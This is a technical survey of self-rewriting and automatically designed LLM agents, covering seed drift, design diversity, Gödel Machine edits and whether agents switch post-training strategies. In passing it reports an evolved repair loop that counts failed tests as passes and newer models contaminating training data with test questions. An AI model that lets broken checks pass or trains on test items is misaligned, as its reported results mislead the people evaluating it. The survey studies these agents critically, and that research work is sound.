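Behavioural measures compare what agents do. A simple one is whether two agents fail on different tasks. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, applied it to question-answering agents designed by a fixed agent. They listed each agent's score on every question and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when two agents solve exactly the same questions and 0 when they solve none of the same questions.

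As El and colleagues point out, this makes strong agents look alike. Two agents that each solve nine of ten questions but fail on different ones share eight successes, so their similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Two agents that each solve only one question, and not the same one, have a similarity of 0. Yet both pairs disagree on two questions. El and colleagues therefore also counted disagreements directly (the Hamming distance) and saw similar trends.

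Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, compared rewritten agents with their seeds. They ran four rewriting methods on two scaffolds and two benchmarks, and tested each of the sixteen final agents eight times per task. All sixteen solved some tasks that the seed had never solved, and failed every time on some that it had. On a set of 97 banking tasks, one agent gained 13 and lost 10, so the share of tasks solved at least once rose by only 3.1 percentage points even though the result changed on 23 tasks.

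Some of this turnover in solved tasks is due to chance. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has about a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Two eight-attempt evaluations of the same unchanged agent would give different results for that task about 45% of the time. Testing the seed agent twice shows how much turnover to expect from chance alone.

An agent's behaviour is also a poor guide to the structure of its code. Among the 31 scaffolds with scores in *Harmony Harness*, the correlation between distance in code and distance in scores was only 0.03. Some pairs with no measured difference in code were 0.9 apart in scores, on a scale that runs to about 1.4. Changing one sentence in a prompt can alter which tasks an agent solves, while a completely redesigned agent may solve the same tasks as before. Task results also don't measure how the agent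 worked. That requires data from its logs, such as how often it switches strategy after a failure.

### Three situations that look alike

Suppose ten lineages all end with an agent that calls a model in a loop and runs the model's commands. The code may have stayed near its seed, which was already a loop, or the model may tend to write loops and would have arrived at one from any starting point. In the second case, the seed's structure had little influence, and the result resembles the seed by coincidence or because people and models favour the same design.

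The observation that separate lineages end up alike fits both explanations. It also fits a third, that the tasks reward one design so strongly that any competent search would find it.

Whether lineages count as alike depends on the level of description. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds for coding agents in eight programming languages, all from the same minimal seed. They compared the scaffolds by Jaccard overlap, the number of items two scaffolds share divided by the number found in either. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average overlap across the seven languages they analysed was 0.55 for general concepts, such as keeping a change small, and 0.12 for concrete details, such as build commands and test locations. A language model assigned the concept labels, so the gap between the levels is more reliable than either number.

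The seed in that study had a short prompt, one shell tool and an empty memory, so the lineages can hardly have inherited most of these shared concepts from it. The concepts more likely come from the model, the common editing procedure or the demands of fixing bugs. Every lineage did begin with the loop, however, so with only one seed, it is unclear whether they share it through inheritance or for one of these other reasons.

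### Starting from different seeds

One can test whether code stays near its seed or drifts to a preferred form by starting from several seeds with clearly different structures and keeping the model, tasks, editing instructions and budget the same. Each seed needs several runs, because a single lineage may end somewhere unusual by chance. If the final programs still differ according to their seeds, the starting code has limited how far they changed, but if they are alike whatever the seed, their similarity has another cause.

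The answer can fall in between. Gurkan and colleagues describe a method that Perez and colleagues used on chains of language models rewriting text, which fits a line through the initial and final values of some property:

final value = a + b × initial value

Suppose each chain's final value equals a + b × its seed's value. If b is 0, every chain ends at the same value, and if b is 1 and a is 0, every chain ends where it began. For example, if seeds making 2, 6 and 10 model calls per task end up as agents making 4, 5 and 6, then b = 0.25 and a = 3.5. A seed making a/(1 − b), or about 4.7, calls would stay unchanged. These agents have moved most of the way to that common value, but they still differ in the same order as their seeds.

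The test works only if the seeds differ in structure, since comparing two loops with different variable names would reveal very little. The runs must also be long enough, because slow drift can look like no change in the first few rounds. The editing instructions should not describe one of the templates, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt did when it named `forward()` as the central function.

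If the endpoints coincide, the cause may still be the evaluator or a fixed interface rather than the model's habits. Repeating the test without selection removes the influence of scores, and repeating it with another model shows whether the common endpoint changes.

The result can also differ between code and behaviour. According to Gurkan and colleagues, the Digital Red Queen project evolved competing programs from diverse starting points, and the programs converged in behaviour but not in code. For programs that manage a language model's memory cache, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) instead suggests that the result depends on the seed. Citing an experiment with a "sterile" seed, it describes the language model as a "local refiner" that does not find structurally distant designs by itself. Both cases concern evolved task programs, not agents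 that rewrite themselves.

### Distance from the seed in self-rewriting agents

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that measures how far the structure of a self-rewriting agent's code moves from its seed. Wang and colleagues report turnover relative to the seed, but for solved tasks rather than code structure. *Self-Harness* (2026) prints lines removed from the initial scaffold alongside their replacements, so readers can inspect particular edits, but it gives no overall measure of distance.

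In simulations for the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues represented each agent as a string of ones and zeros and counted the positions where it differed from the string for an ideal agent. This distance measures progress, not departure from the seed, because two agents can be equally far from the ideal and very different from each other.

The tool in *Harmony Harness* comes closest to what is needed because it has a setting that adds the starting scaffolds to the comparison. Yu and colleagues explain that this lets users measure how far a run has moved from its starting point. The setting is off by default, and the published distances cover only the evolved versions.

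## What do self-rewriting agents change, and what do they keep?

Several projects have published their best agents' code or described the changes in detail. Most of the additions are extra steps around the original loop or easier-to-use versions of its tools.

| Best agent | What the edits added | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Finer viewing and editing of files, repeated attempts, a model that picks the best attempt | The frozen model, and `forward()` as the entry point named in the diagnosis prompt |
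| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | A planning phase, a checklist, up to five rounds of tests and repairs | The model, `forward()`, and the function that runs the model with its tools |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | A trace from failing tests to the code behind them, up to two revisions, a filter on the final patch | The same parts as in the Polyglot agent |
| Gödel Agent, four question-answering benchmarks | Several answers per question and a vote, with added roles, examples or checks | Step-by-step answers from a language model |
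| Gödel Agent, Game of 24 (one run) | An exhaustive search | The name and input of the `solver` function |

### Better tools and repeated attempts

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved edit tool can show a range of lines and replace a chosen string. The seed agent could already do both through its shell, and the shell tool's description includes a command for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file. The change made these operations easier to call but didn't extend what the agent could do. The details of such a tool still matter, because Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of finer editing led to very different scores.

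The changes to the workflow went further. Some evolved agents attempt a task several times, show the model its earlier attempts before it tries again, and use another model to choose among the results. This is close to the redesign described earlier, in which a program requests twenty solutions and returns the best one. But each attempt is still a full run of a tool-using agent, not a single reply.

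### Three edits to the Mendel Gödel Machine's seed

The Mendel Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent is number 16 of the 24 the run produced. It descends from the seed through agents 2 and 9, so it is three edits from the start. In the seed, `forward()` builds a prompt describing the task and passes it once to the function `chat_with_agent`.

The first edit changed only the prompt. It told the model to read the task's tests, class definitions and stubs (files with empty functions to fill in) before writing anything, and to implement exactly the interfaces it found there.

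The second edit split the work into two phases. In the first, the model lists the required classes, function signatures and error messages in a structured plan, called a contract, without writing any code. In the second, the program pastes the contract into a new prompt, and the model implements it. The model must also mark each of six checklist items as a pass or a fail and give evidence.

The third edit added a loop that runs the tests and returns any failures to the model. Simplified, the result looks like this:

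```
def forward(task):
    plan = chat_with_agent("List what the tests require. Write no code.")
    chat_with_agent("Implement this plan and check your work: " + plan)
    repeat at most 5 times:
        result = run_tests()
        if result.exit_code == 0:
            stop
        chat_with_agent("Fix these failures: " + result.output + plan)
```

The seed's `forward()` calls `chat_with_agent` once, while the new agent can call it up to seven times in one continuing conversation. Liu and colleagues' description of the seed as a single-turn code generator applies only to `forward()`. The function `chat_with_agent` gives the model tools and returns a count of the model calls it used, so even the seed could call the model many times on one task.

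The distance from the seed therefore depends on which layer one compares. `forward()` has a new workflow, with a loop and a condition that the seed did not have, and the program now controls when to plan and when to test instead of leaving both to the model. That workflow still runs the same inner routine, and the model, the edit tool, the entry function and the class that contains it are also unchanged.

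The repair loop may also do less than it appears to. It stops when the tests return exit code 0, the usual signal for success. The helper that runs the tests gets the code by searching the printed output for "exit code", and it assumes 0 if those words are missing. Many test programs do not print them, and unless the shell tool adds them, a failed test run counts as a pass and the loop ends without a repair. The agent's high score is not evidence that the third edit works as intended.

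The additions did help outside Polyglot. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the agent solved 16, compared with 10 for the seed. On 60 tasks from a multilingual version of SWE-bench, it solved 33, compared with 25 for the seed.

#### A similar pattern on SWE-bench

The best agent from the Mendel Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run has different additions of much the same kind. Before editing, it collects the names of relevant tests and traces them to the code that probably needs fixing. It can revise its fix up to twice if tests still fail. It also records which files the model has opened, then removes parts of the patch that are barely related to those files or the problem description. `forward()` still calls `chat_with_agent` with the same model, but now up to three times.

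This filter can itself lose the original fix. It resets the repository before applying the shortened patch, and if the patch does not apply, the code only prints a warning.

The Darwin and Mendel agents both have a class called `AgenticSystem` with a `forward()` function because people copied the code from one project to the next. A comment in the Mendel Polyglot agent's main file credits the Darwin Gödel Machine's repository as its source. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that separate searches arrive at the same design.

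#### Many proposals, one idea

The run that produced agent 16 kept proposing related changes. Liu and colleagues plotted an embedding of the written description of each proposed change. Most of the Mendel descriptions cluster around reading the tests, extracting the exact requirements and checking the code against them. Descriptions from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which started from the same seed, are more spread out and include new tools, repeated testing and ways to explore a repository.

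Liu and colleagues take the tight cluster as a sign that the Mendel changes are general, since almost any programming task has requirements to extract. They may be right, and the Mendel agent did score higher, but the cluster also means that many of the 24 edits were versions of one idea. A search that refines a single good idea can do well while exploring few designs. The plot covers descriptions rather than code, so it cannot show how similar the resulting programs were.

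### How many edits separate an agent from its seed?

Even if every edit were substantial, an agent with few edits behind it would still contain much of its seed. Suppose each edit replaces a random 5% of the program's lines. The share of the seed's lines left after n edits is then

0.95<sup>n</sup>

How much of the seed program survives depends on the number of edits, even when the edits are of the same kind. About 86% remains after three edits, and less than 2% after eighty.

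A run of eighty rounds does not put eighty edits behind its best agent. With an archive, the versions form a tree, and each new agent adds one edit to whichever parent the program picked. Suppose the program picks parents completely at random and keeps every child. The first child is one edit from the seed. The second has either the seed or the first child as its parent, so it is 1.5 edits away on average. Continuing in this way, the average for the nth child is

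1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The eightieth child would be about five edits from the seed, which would leave 77% of the seed in place. The sixteenth would be an estimated 3.4 edits from the seed, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent 16 is three edits from it.

Real selection rules are not uniform. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers and agents with few children. Both tend to be recent, so its lineages are probably longer than this estimate, though discarding broken children shortens them. The longest lineages come from a run without an archive, where every edit builds on the latest working version. If half of the edits worked, the last agent after eighty rounds would be the result of forty edits and would keep 13% of the seed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the runs without an archive improved the least, so a long chain of edits doesn't guarantee a better agent.

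The choice of the final agent also favours short lineages. Two later agents in the Mendel run, numbers 20 and 23, had perfect scores, but on only 15 and 4 test attempts. Agent 16 had solved 91% of its 35 attempts. An agent with a 91% success rate would get four out of four about 70% of the time, and fifteen out of fifteen about a quarter of the time, so Liu and colleagues had good reason to prefer the agent with more results. This preference disadvantages agents created late in a run, which have had little time to collect results. In three comparison runs of the same length, the chosen agents were numbers 18, 14 and 6.

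#### What survived in the Mendel agent

Real edits add code rather than replacing random lines. By a rough count from the line numbers in the published changes, the three edits to the Mendel Polyglot agent added a net 14, 202 and 119 lines to its main file. The third also created two new files totaling 231 lines.

The agent kept most of the seed code above `main()` in its main file, but most of the code there is now new. The seed had about 185 lines in that part of the file. All the changes to them fall within a stretch of about 26 lines in and around `forward()`, so at least 85% of the seed's lines survive. They make up only about a third of that part now because it has grown to about 520 lines.

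Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones instead of the seed. The second edit replaced nearly all the text the first had added with a longer version of the same instruction. Under the model of random replacement, this would count as further movement away from the seed, although the idea had not changed.

### Do earlier designs help a designer find new ones?

A search might stay near its starting designs because the model makes little use of what the search has already found. El and colleagues tested this with a fixed designer that writes other agents, as in ADAS, so their results are about how a model proposes designs rather than how an agent rewrites itself.

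GPT-4o wrote the agents, which used GPT-3.5 to answer questions from the four benchmarks that the ADAS experiments had used. Each run began with seven human designs and added 30 new agents. El and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which earlier agents the designer sees:

- **Cumulative:** the designer sees every agent so far, as in ADAS.
- **Parallel:** it sees only the seven human designs, so each new agent is a fresh attempt.
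- **Evolutionary:** it sees the seven agents with the best scores so far.

For each run, they took the agent with the best score on the questions used in the search and tested it on separate questions. These are the averages over three runs:

| Benchmark | Best human design | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
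| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the designer all of its earlier work (the cumulative condition) produced worse agents, on average, than showing it none (the parallel condition). Most of that gap comes from MGSM, the mathematics benchmark. Without MGSM, the averages are 55.9 for cumulative, 57.2 for parallel and 55.8 for evolutionary. These averages are close for an experiment with three runs per condition.

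El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary method improves learning. On MGSM, it clearly beats the cumulative method, but its advantage over the parallel method is doubtful. On the questions used in the search, the best evolutionary agents averaged 60.3 and the best parallel agents 60.0. The averages for each run's fifteen best agents were further apart, at 53.1 and 51.2. On the separate test questions, the parallel agents scored slightly higher.

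In the parallel condition, every new agent is one step from the human designs, however long the run lasts. Taking thirty such steps and picking the best result worked about as well as basing new designs on earlier good ones. Much of the gain in such searches may therefore come from trying many variations on the starting designs, with little improvement building up from round to round.

#### Similar agents and high coverage

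El and colleagues also compared which questions the agents answered correctly. The designed agents often behaved alike, and the evolutionary method generally produced the most similar ones. The parallel method produced slightly more varied agents with about the same scores, so choosing successful parents seems to have narrowed the search without much benefit on new questions.

The cumulative agents were the least alike, but they were also the weakest, and cosine similarity is biased towards strong agents, which explains some of the difference.

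El and colleagues pooled the 90 agents from each condition's three runs and measured the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly. This share averaged 94.2% for the cumulative method, 95.9% for the parallel method and 94.4% for the evolutionary method. Such broad coverage seems at first to contradict the finding of low diversity.

Agents with similar strengths can also reach high coverage. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten independent guesses include the right answer about 94% of the time. Guessing helps much less on MGSM, where the answer is a number, and coverage there was still between 89% and 95%. But if each of 90 agents had an independent 5% chance of solving a hard problem, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. Coverage alone therefore cannot show whether the agents specialised in different questions or the model's randomness gave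 each question many chances.

The automatically designed agents also cost more per question than the human-designed ones. El and colleagues added the cost of the search and calculated how many questions an agent would have to answer before its correct answers became cheaper than those of a human design. With the parallel method, this took about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. In every other case, the human design remained cheaper per correct answer, however many questions the agents answered. The cumulative method had the highest running costs, and its design costs grew with every round as the prompt got longer.

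### When an agent replaces its method

The clearest case of an agent abandoning its starting method is the Gödel Agent run on the Game of 24 described earlier. The starting solver only prompted GPT-4 for an expression that makes 24, and the agent replaced it with a search program.

The new solver picks two numbers, combines them with one of the four arithmetic operations, and repeats the process with the three numbers that remain, then with two. There are 12 ordered ways to pick two numbers from four, 6 from three and 2 from two, with four operations each time:

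(12 × 4) × (6 × 4) × (2 × 4) = 9,216

A computer can check all of these in a moment. The program repeats the search for each of the 24 orderings of the input, which is unnecessary but takes little time.

This algorithm differs from the original in both code and behaviour, which shows that such agents can do more than adjust the method they start with. The `solver` function kept its name and input, as the agent's instructions required. The agent removed the language model from the solver but still used one in the routine that rewrites the solver.

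In one run that kept the model, the largest gains came from using code to check the model's answers, which added more than 10 percentage points, and from retrying with additional data, which added more than 15. Yin and colleagues chose the two cases as representative examples and do not report how often each outcome occurred. But they write that "several" runs kept the model, so switching to search was probably not the usual result.

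#### A change that did not last

In one run on MGSM, the agent also stopped using the language model for a time. At the sixth iteration, its solver was an ordinary program that collected the numbers in a question and looked for English keywords. If it found "sum" or "total", it added the numbers. If it found no keywords, it answered 0.

This method fails on very simple questions. Given "Sam has 3 apples and buys 4. How many in total?", the program answers 3, because it does not recognise "4." with a full stop as a number. It also looks for English keywords, which do not appear in MGSM's questions in languages such as Chinese. By the fourteenth iteration, the solver was calling GPT-3.5 again, now with examples and instructions to check the arithmetic. It was still calling GPT-3.5 at the twentieth, with a longer and stranger prompt.

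In this case, the agent could write a very different program, but one that was much worse at the task. The Game of 24 has a small set of possible solutions and an exact test for a correct one. A school math word problem has to be understood first, and a short program without a language model is poorly suited to that.

#### Familiar methods in the final agents

The best solvers from Gödel Agent's main experiments all call GPT-3.5, request several answers and choose the most common one. This technique, known as self-consistency, was already among the human designs that Yin and colleagues used for comparison. The DROP solver asks for five answers in each of three expert roles. The MGSM solver adds an instruction to verify each step, and the MMLU solver adds example questions.

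The GPQA solver also requests five answers and takes a vote, but it sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. The five answers will usually be nearly identical, so the vote adds little. Yin and colleagues describe this solver as highly diverse, although the published version uses only one role, a science professor.

People also suggested some of these methods in the agent's prompt. They recommended debate between models, stepping back to general principles and assigning roles, and told the agent to try other approaches when its score stopped improving. The use of roles in the final solvers may therefore come from the prompt, the model's training or both. The recommended methods did not include the search program for the Game of 24.

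## Do agents change strategy when the first one fails?

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in agents that train another language model. These agents do not rewrite their own code, so the study can show lock-in to a procedure but not to a program. It is still relevant because the agents were free to change their approach and got regular evidence of how well it was working.

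### What counts as a change of strategy

The data come from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a base model, a target test, one GPU and ten hours. It gets no starter code or training data and may use any training method. The main rules forbid training on the test's questions and substituting a different model for the one provided.

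Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 of these sessions, covering seven tests, four base models and three scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode). An agent can train the model several times in one session. For each training run, they recorded a strategy with three parts:

- **Algorithm:** for example, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards its own good answers.
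- **Data source:** existing datasets, data that a model generated during the session, or a mixture.
- **Stages:** for example, supervised fine-tuning alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

Everything else counts as execution, including learning rates, data formatting and bug fixes. The switch rate is the share of adjacent pairs of training runs in which at least one part of the strategy changes from the first run to the second. A session with five training runs has four adjacent pairs, so if the strategy changes once, the switch rate is 25%.

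### How often the strategy changed

The strategy changed in only 74 of 3,557 adjacent pairs (2.1%). The data source changed in 38 pairs, the algorithm in 35 and the stages in one. All 35 algorithm changes came from 16 sessions, although 900 sessions trained a model at least once.

| Scaffold | Most common first strategy | Pairs with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full fine-tuning (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
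| Codex CLI | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | Full fine-tuning (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually trains a small set of added ones. The first choice between them depended more on the agent than on the task. In all 28 combinations of test and base model, Claude Code used full fine-tuning more often than Codex CLI did. Both methods are forms of supervised fine-tuning, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Rank and colleagues had already found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning.

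Some evidence suggests that failure prompted agents to change strategy. With Claude Code, the switch rate was 10.6% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test where the trained models averaged 4.9%, and zero on a function-calling test where they averaged 86%. But OpenCode's models scored even lower on AIME, averaging 1.8%, and its agents changed strategy in only one of 196 pairs.

The 2.1% figure is probably a little low. Lim and colleagues could identify the data source for only 1,401 of the 3,557 pairs, so any change of source in the others went uncounted. If sources changed equally often there, the overall rate would be about 3.7%. However, some of the changes they counted may have been the second stage of the agent's original plan rather than a revision of it. In the sessions that Rank and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning always followed a supervised stage, as in a well-known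 published recipe.

### The strategy gap and the execution gap

A session can fall short because it uses a poor strategy or because it carries out a good one badly. Lim and colleagues separate the two for a session that never changes strategy:

V* − V = (V* − V*(s<sub>1</sub>)) + (V*(s<sub>1</sub>) − V)

Here V is the best score the session achieved, V*(s<sub>1</sub>) is the best score its first strategy could achieve with ideal settings, and V* is the best score any strategy could achieve. The first bracket is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap.

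For example, suppose the best possible score is 80, supervised fine-tuning could reach 60, and a session using it scores 50. The 30-point gap consists of a strategy gap of 20 and an execution gap of 10. Better fine-tuning can recover at most 10 points. A better strategy can still produce a worse score. If the agent had chosen the strategy that can reach 80 but implemented it badly and scored 45, the strategy gap would be zero and the execution gap 35.

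Nobody knows the two maximum scores for a real task, so the formula cannot be used directly to divide up a session's shortfall. Lim and colleagues instead gave agents different kinds of help and observed whether the agents changed strategy. In these experiments, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 trained one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short Python functions) and AIME 2025. Each set-up had three ten-hour sessions per test.

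### Does more experience help?

An agent might stay with a failing strategy because it loses track of its results or does not know the alternatives. Lim and colleagues therefore gave the agent a journal of plans and results, a library of advice drawn from open-source training projects, and a second agent that diagnosed each trained model and suggested improvements.

These aids raised the average score across the three tests from 33.3% to 48.6%. The official assistant version of the same model averaged 62.8%. Removing the second agent caused the largest drop, to 38.0%.

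The main agent still did not change strategy. In one session per test, Lim and colleagues compared the second agent's suggestions with what the main agent did next. It adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In the HumanEval session, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 evaluations. The main agent wrote scripts for it but never ran them, and trained 14 variants with supervised fine-tuning instead.

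The contrast between 22 out of 22 and 0 out of 21 is weaker than it looks. The counts include repeats of the same advice, so a single decision against reinforcement learning could account for all 11 refusals on HumanEval. Advice is also less likely to come up again once the agent has followed it. A safer conclusion is that in three sessions, the agent never acted on advice to change strategy.

Some of that advice may also have been wrong. On AIME, the second agent three times suggested a supervised warm-up to a main agent that was using only reinforcement learning. In another AIME session, the main agent checked whether a warm-up was necessary and found that the base model could already produce answers in the required format.

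Both agents ran on Opus 4.6, so the model could recognise a stalled strategy and name an alternative when its job was to evaluate. Ignorance of the alternatives therefore cannot explain why it did not switch strategies when running the experiments.

### Does more reasoning help?

With the aids, the agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as without them. Most of the benefit came early. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, the agent solved one more problem with roughly 14 million extra tokens, which could be chance. The agent used the additional computation to refine its existing strategy.

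This is weaker evidence than the test of experience because Lim and colleagues tracked how many tokens the agent used as it worked, but did not vary its reasoning while holding everything else constant. They found that working longer under the same set-up did not lead to a new strategy, but their result does not show what would happen if the agent reasoned at length about whether to continue.

### Does an instruction to switch help?

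Lim and colleagues first had a person review the agent's plan before training began. On AIME, the agent proposed supervised fine-tuning, and the reviewer told it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning. The agent did so competently and even dropped the supervised warm-up the reviewer had allowed. But it then stuck to reinforcement learning just as firmly. It reached its best score early, and most later training runs scored zero.

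They then tested stepping in partway through by taking completed sessions that had used the aids and restarting each from an intermediate point. In one branch, they told the agent to switch to a particular alternative based on reinforcement learning. In the other, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative. Both branches had as much time left as the original session had at that point. The last row of the table gives the average of the three separate sessions in which the agent had the same aids but no instruction to switch.

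| | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original continuation | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch to a named alternative | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Average of separate sessions | 77.3% | 62.8% | 1.7 of 30 |

In every case, the agent scored higher when it was told which method to switch to than when it continued its original approach, by up to 17.44 points. When asked only to reconsider, it kept supervised fine-tuning every time and went back to adjusting data and settings.

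The gains are less impressive when compared with the separate sessions. The GSM8K session that Lim and colleagues chose to restart had gone unusually badly, and even after the switch it scored 12 points below the average session without a switch. On HumanEval, switching only raised the score to the average for sessions without a switch. One agent also wrote in its journal that supervised fine-tuning levelled off at 102 or 103 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Solving 103 gives 62.8%, the same score that the other session reached by switching.

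Switching strategies helped from those starting points. But the difference between the branches does not measure the strategy gap, because executing the old strategy better might have gained as much.

### Is the decision to switch what is missing?

Lim and colleagues conclude that agents have the skill and resources to use another strategy but lack "the decision to reopen a committed strategy and try another one". The experiments fit this conclusion. The main agent declined to switch when the second agent named an alternative without requiring it, and it also kept its strategy when asked to reconsider without being given an alternative. It switched only when an instruction named the alternative and required the change.

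That instruction did more than make the agent switch. Lim and colleagues chose the branch points and the alternatives after seeing how the sessions had ended, so the agent also benefited from human judgement and hindsight. They did not test requiring a switch while letting the agent choose the new strategy, which would show whether agents can find a good alternative once they have to leave the old one.

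There were also few trials, with only one request to reconsider per test. If such a request worked a third of the time, three in a row would still fail about 30% of the time. All the controlled experiments used the same base model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

Staying with a strategy may also be sensible when time is short. Switches in the larger set of sessions had mixed results. One change of algorithm raised a writing score from 8% to 16.7%, while another lowered an outside measure of quality from 0.539 to 0.478. Of the 35 algorithm changes, 15 went back to supervised fine-tuning.

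#### Why might an agent stay?

Lim and colleagues suggest that agents don't reconsider their strategy because recent results and logs crowd out the larger question as the context grows. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested whether a record of failed work makes search agents less likely to change approach. A Qwen model switched in every trial when it had no history, in 87% of trials with a neutral history, and in only 23.5% with a history of failed work. The content of the history therefore mattered more than its length.

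This resembles the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue something because of what they have already put into it. But the Qwen model switched even less when the history described the work as someone else's, so attachment to its own effort is an unlikely cause. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in another model, gpt-oss-120B, but it used written scenarios rather than long tasks.

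The way people organise an agent's work can also keep it from changing strategy. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran one experiment at a time, always built on the current best design and discarded any change that did not improve it. These rules amount to a greedy local search, regardless of what the model would do without them. They cannot fully explain the post-training results, because PostTrainBench does not impose them.

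### How often should an agent switch?

Lim and colleagues have no human comparison for their 2.1% switch rate. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a related task, building prediction models for Kaggle competitions. An edit counted as a pivot if it changed the underlying model, the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation method. People pivoted in 25% of their edits and Codex in 9%. MLEvolve, an agent that searches many branches using the same language model as Codex, pivoted in 58%.

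Pivoting more often did not lead to better results. In the three steps after a pivot, people had more improvements than setbacks, while MLEvolve's improvements and setbacks cancelled out. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in post-training, where some agents tried one recipe after another without examining why the model was failing.

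Yan and colleagues also found that top competitors returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible. Codex did so once across all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. The researchers attribute this to the agents' lack of a searchable history and of a mechanism for judging when to change direction. In the post-training experiments, the agent had a journal of its results and still did not switch strategies, so a record of results is not enough by itself.

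Newer systems change strategy more often. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which also used PostTrainBench, starts each session by listing possible strategies from more than 300 research papers. It changed the training objective or data source from one training run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code using the same model, GLM-5.2. It scored 39.0 overall, and Claude Code scored 31.7. Switching more often is not the only reason for the higher score, because TrainExplorer also changes only one component at a time.

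Whether an agent changes strategy may also depend on the model. *From Search to Research* (2026) studied agents that search for signals to predict investment returns. It found that Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often changed their approach when the evidence undermined it, while the lower-scoring MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were more likely to keep adjusting the same one. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 5 in preliminary sessions but chose the older Opus 4.6 for their experiments, because the newer models they tried either gave erratic results or contaminated the training data with test questions. Their controlled results may therefore overstate how firmly current models stick to a first strategy.

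## Does the language model keep returning to the same few program forms?

In the post-training experiments, the first choice of training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Language models may similarly favor certain forms when they write programs. A model's prior is the set of forms it tends to write because of its training, regardless of the code it receives. If most of the agents in its training data call a model in a loop, it will probably write a loop when it rewrites an agent.

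A strong prior for certain program forms should move an unusual seed away from its original design, while anchoring, where the model mostly copies the code in front of it, should preserve that design. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a model rewrites something many times without any scoring of the results. Researchers have run these experiments on small artificial programs, Java files and written instructions, but not on a complete agent.

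### Three hundred edits without selection

Gurkan and colleagues asked a model to change a program written in their small grid-world language, then to change the result, and so on for 300 edits. They accepted every valid program. Each request contained only the current program, the rules of the language and an instruction, so the model had no record of earlier versions.

In the main experiment, Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains with random subtree mutation, an older technique that replaces a randomly chosen part of a program with randomly generated code.

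Each random chain visited about 270 distinct programs and 143 distinct skeletons, so the programming language allows many of both. With the language model, 71% of the chains visited fewer than 100 programs, and 87% fewer than 20 skeletons. The paper reports a median of about 10 skeletons, although the counts in its appendix give 7. In a chain with fewer than 20 skeletons, more than 93% of the edits produced a skeleton the chain had already used. Most chains produced nearly all their variety in the first 50 to 100 edits.

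#### Why a chain can alternate between two programs

Many chains fell into short cycles, often of just two programs. In one chain, most of the 300 edits switched between the same two programs.

This can happen even if the model has no strong preference for either program. Suppose the most likely edit to program A gives program B, and the most likely edit to B gives A. The model receives only the current program, so nothing in the request shows that it is undoing its last change. If it makes some other edit 2% of the time, the chain will alternate for 50 steps on average before it leaves the pair.

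Gurkan and colleagues compared all the versions within a chain. They found that a chain would get stuck among a few nearly identical programs for dozens of edits, jump to a very different program, and get stuck again.

They also cite similar results outside programming. Models that repeatedly paraphrase a text often end up alternating between two versions. In another experiment, 700 chains that turned text into images and back ended in just 12 visual motifs.

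#### The wording of the instruction

Gurkan and colleagues chose four of the 50 instructions and ran each of them 30 times from the same starting program. The averages differ enormously:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
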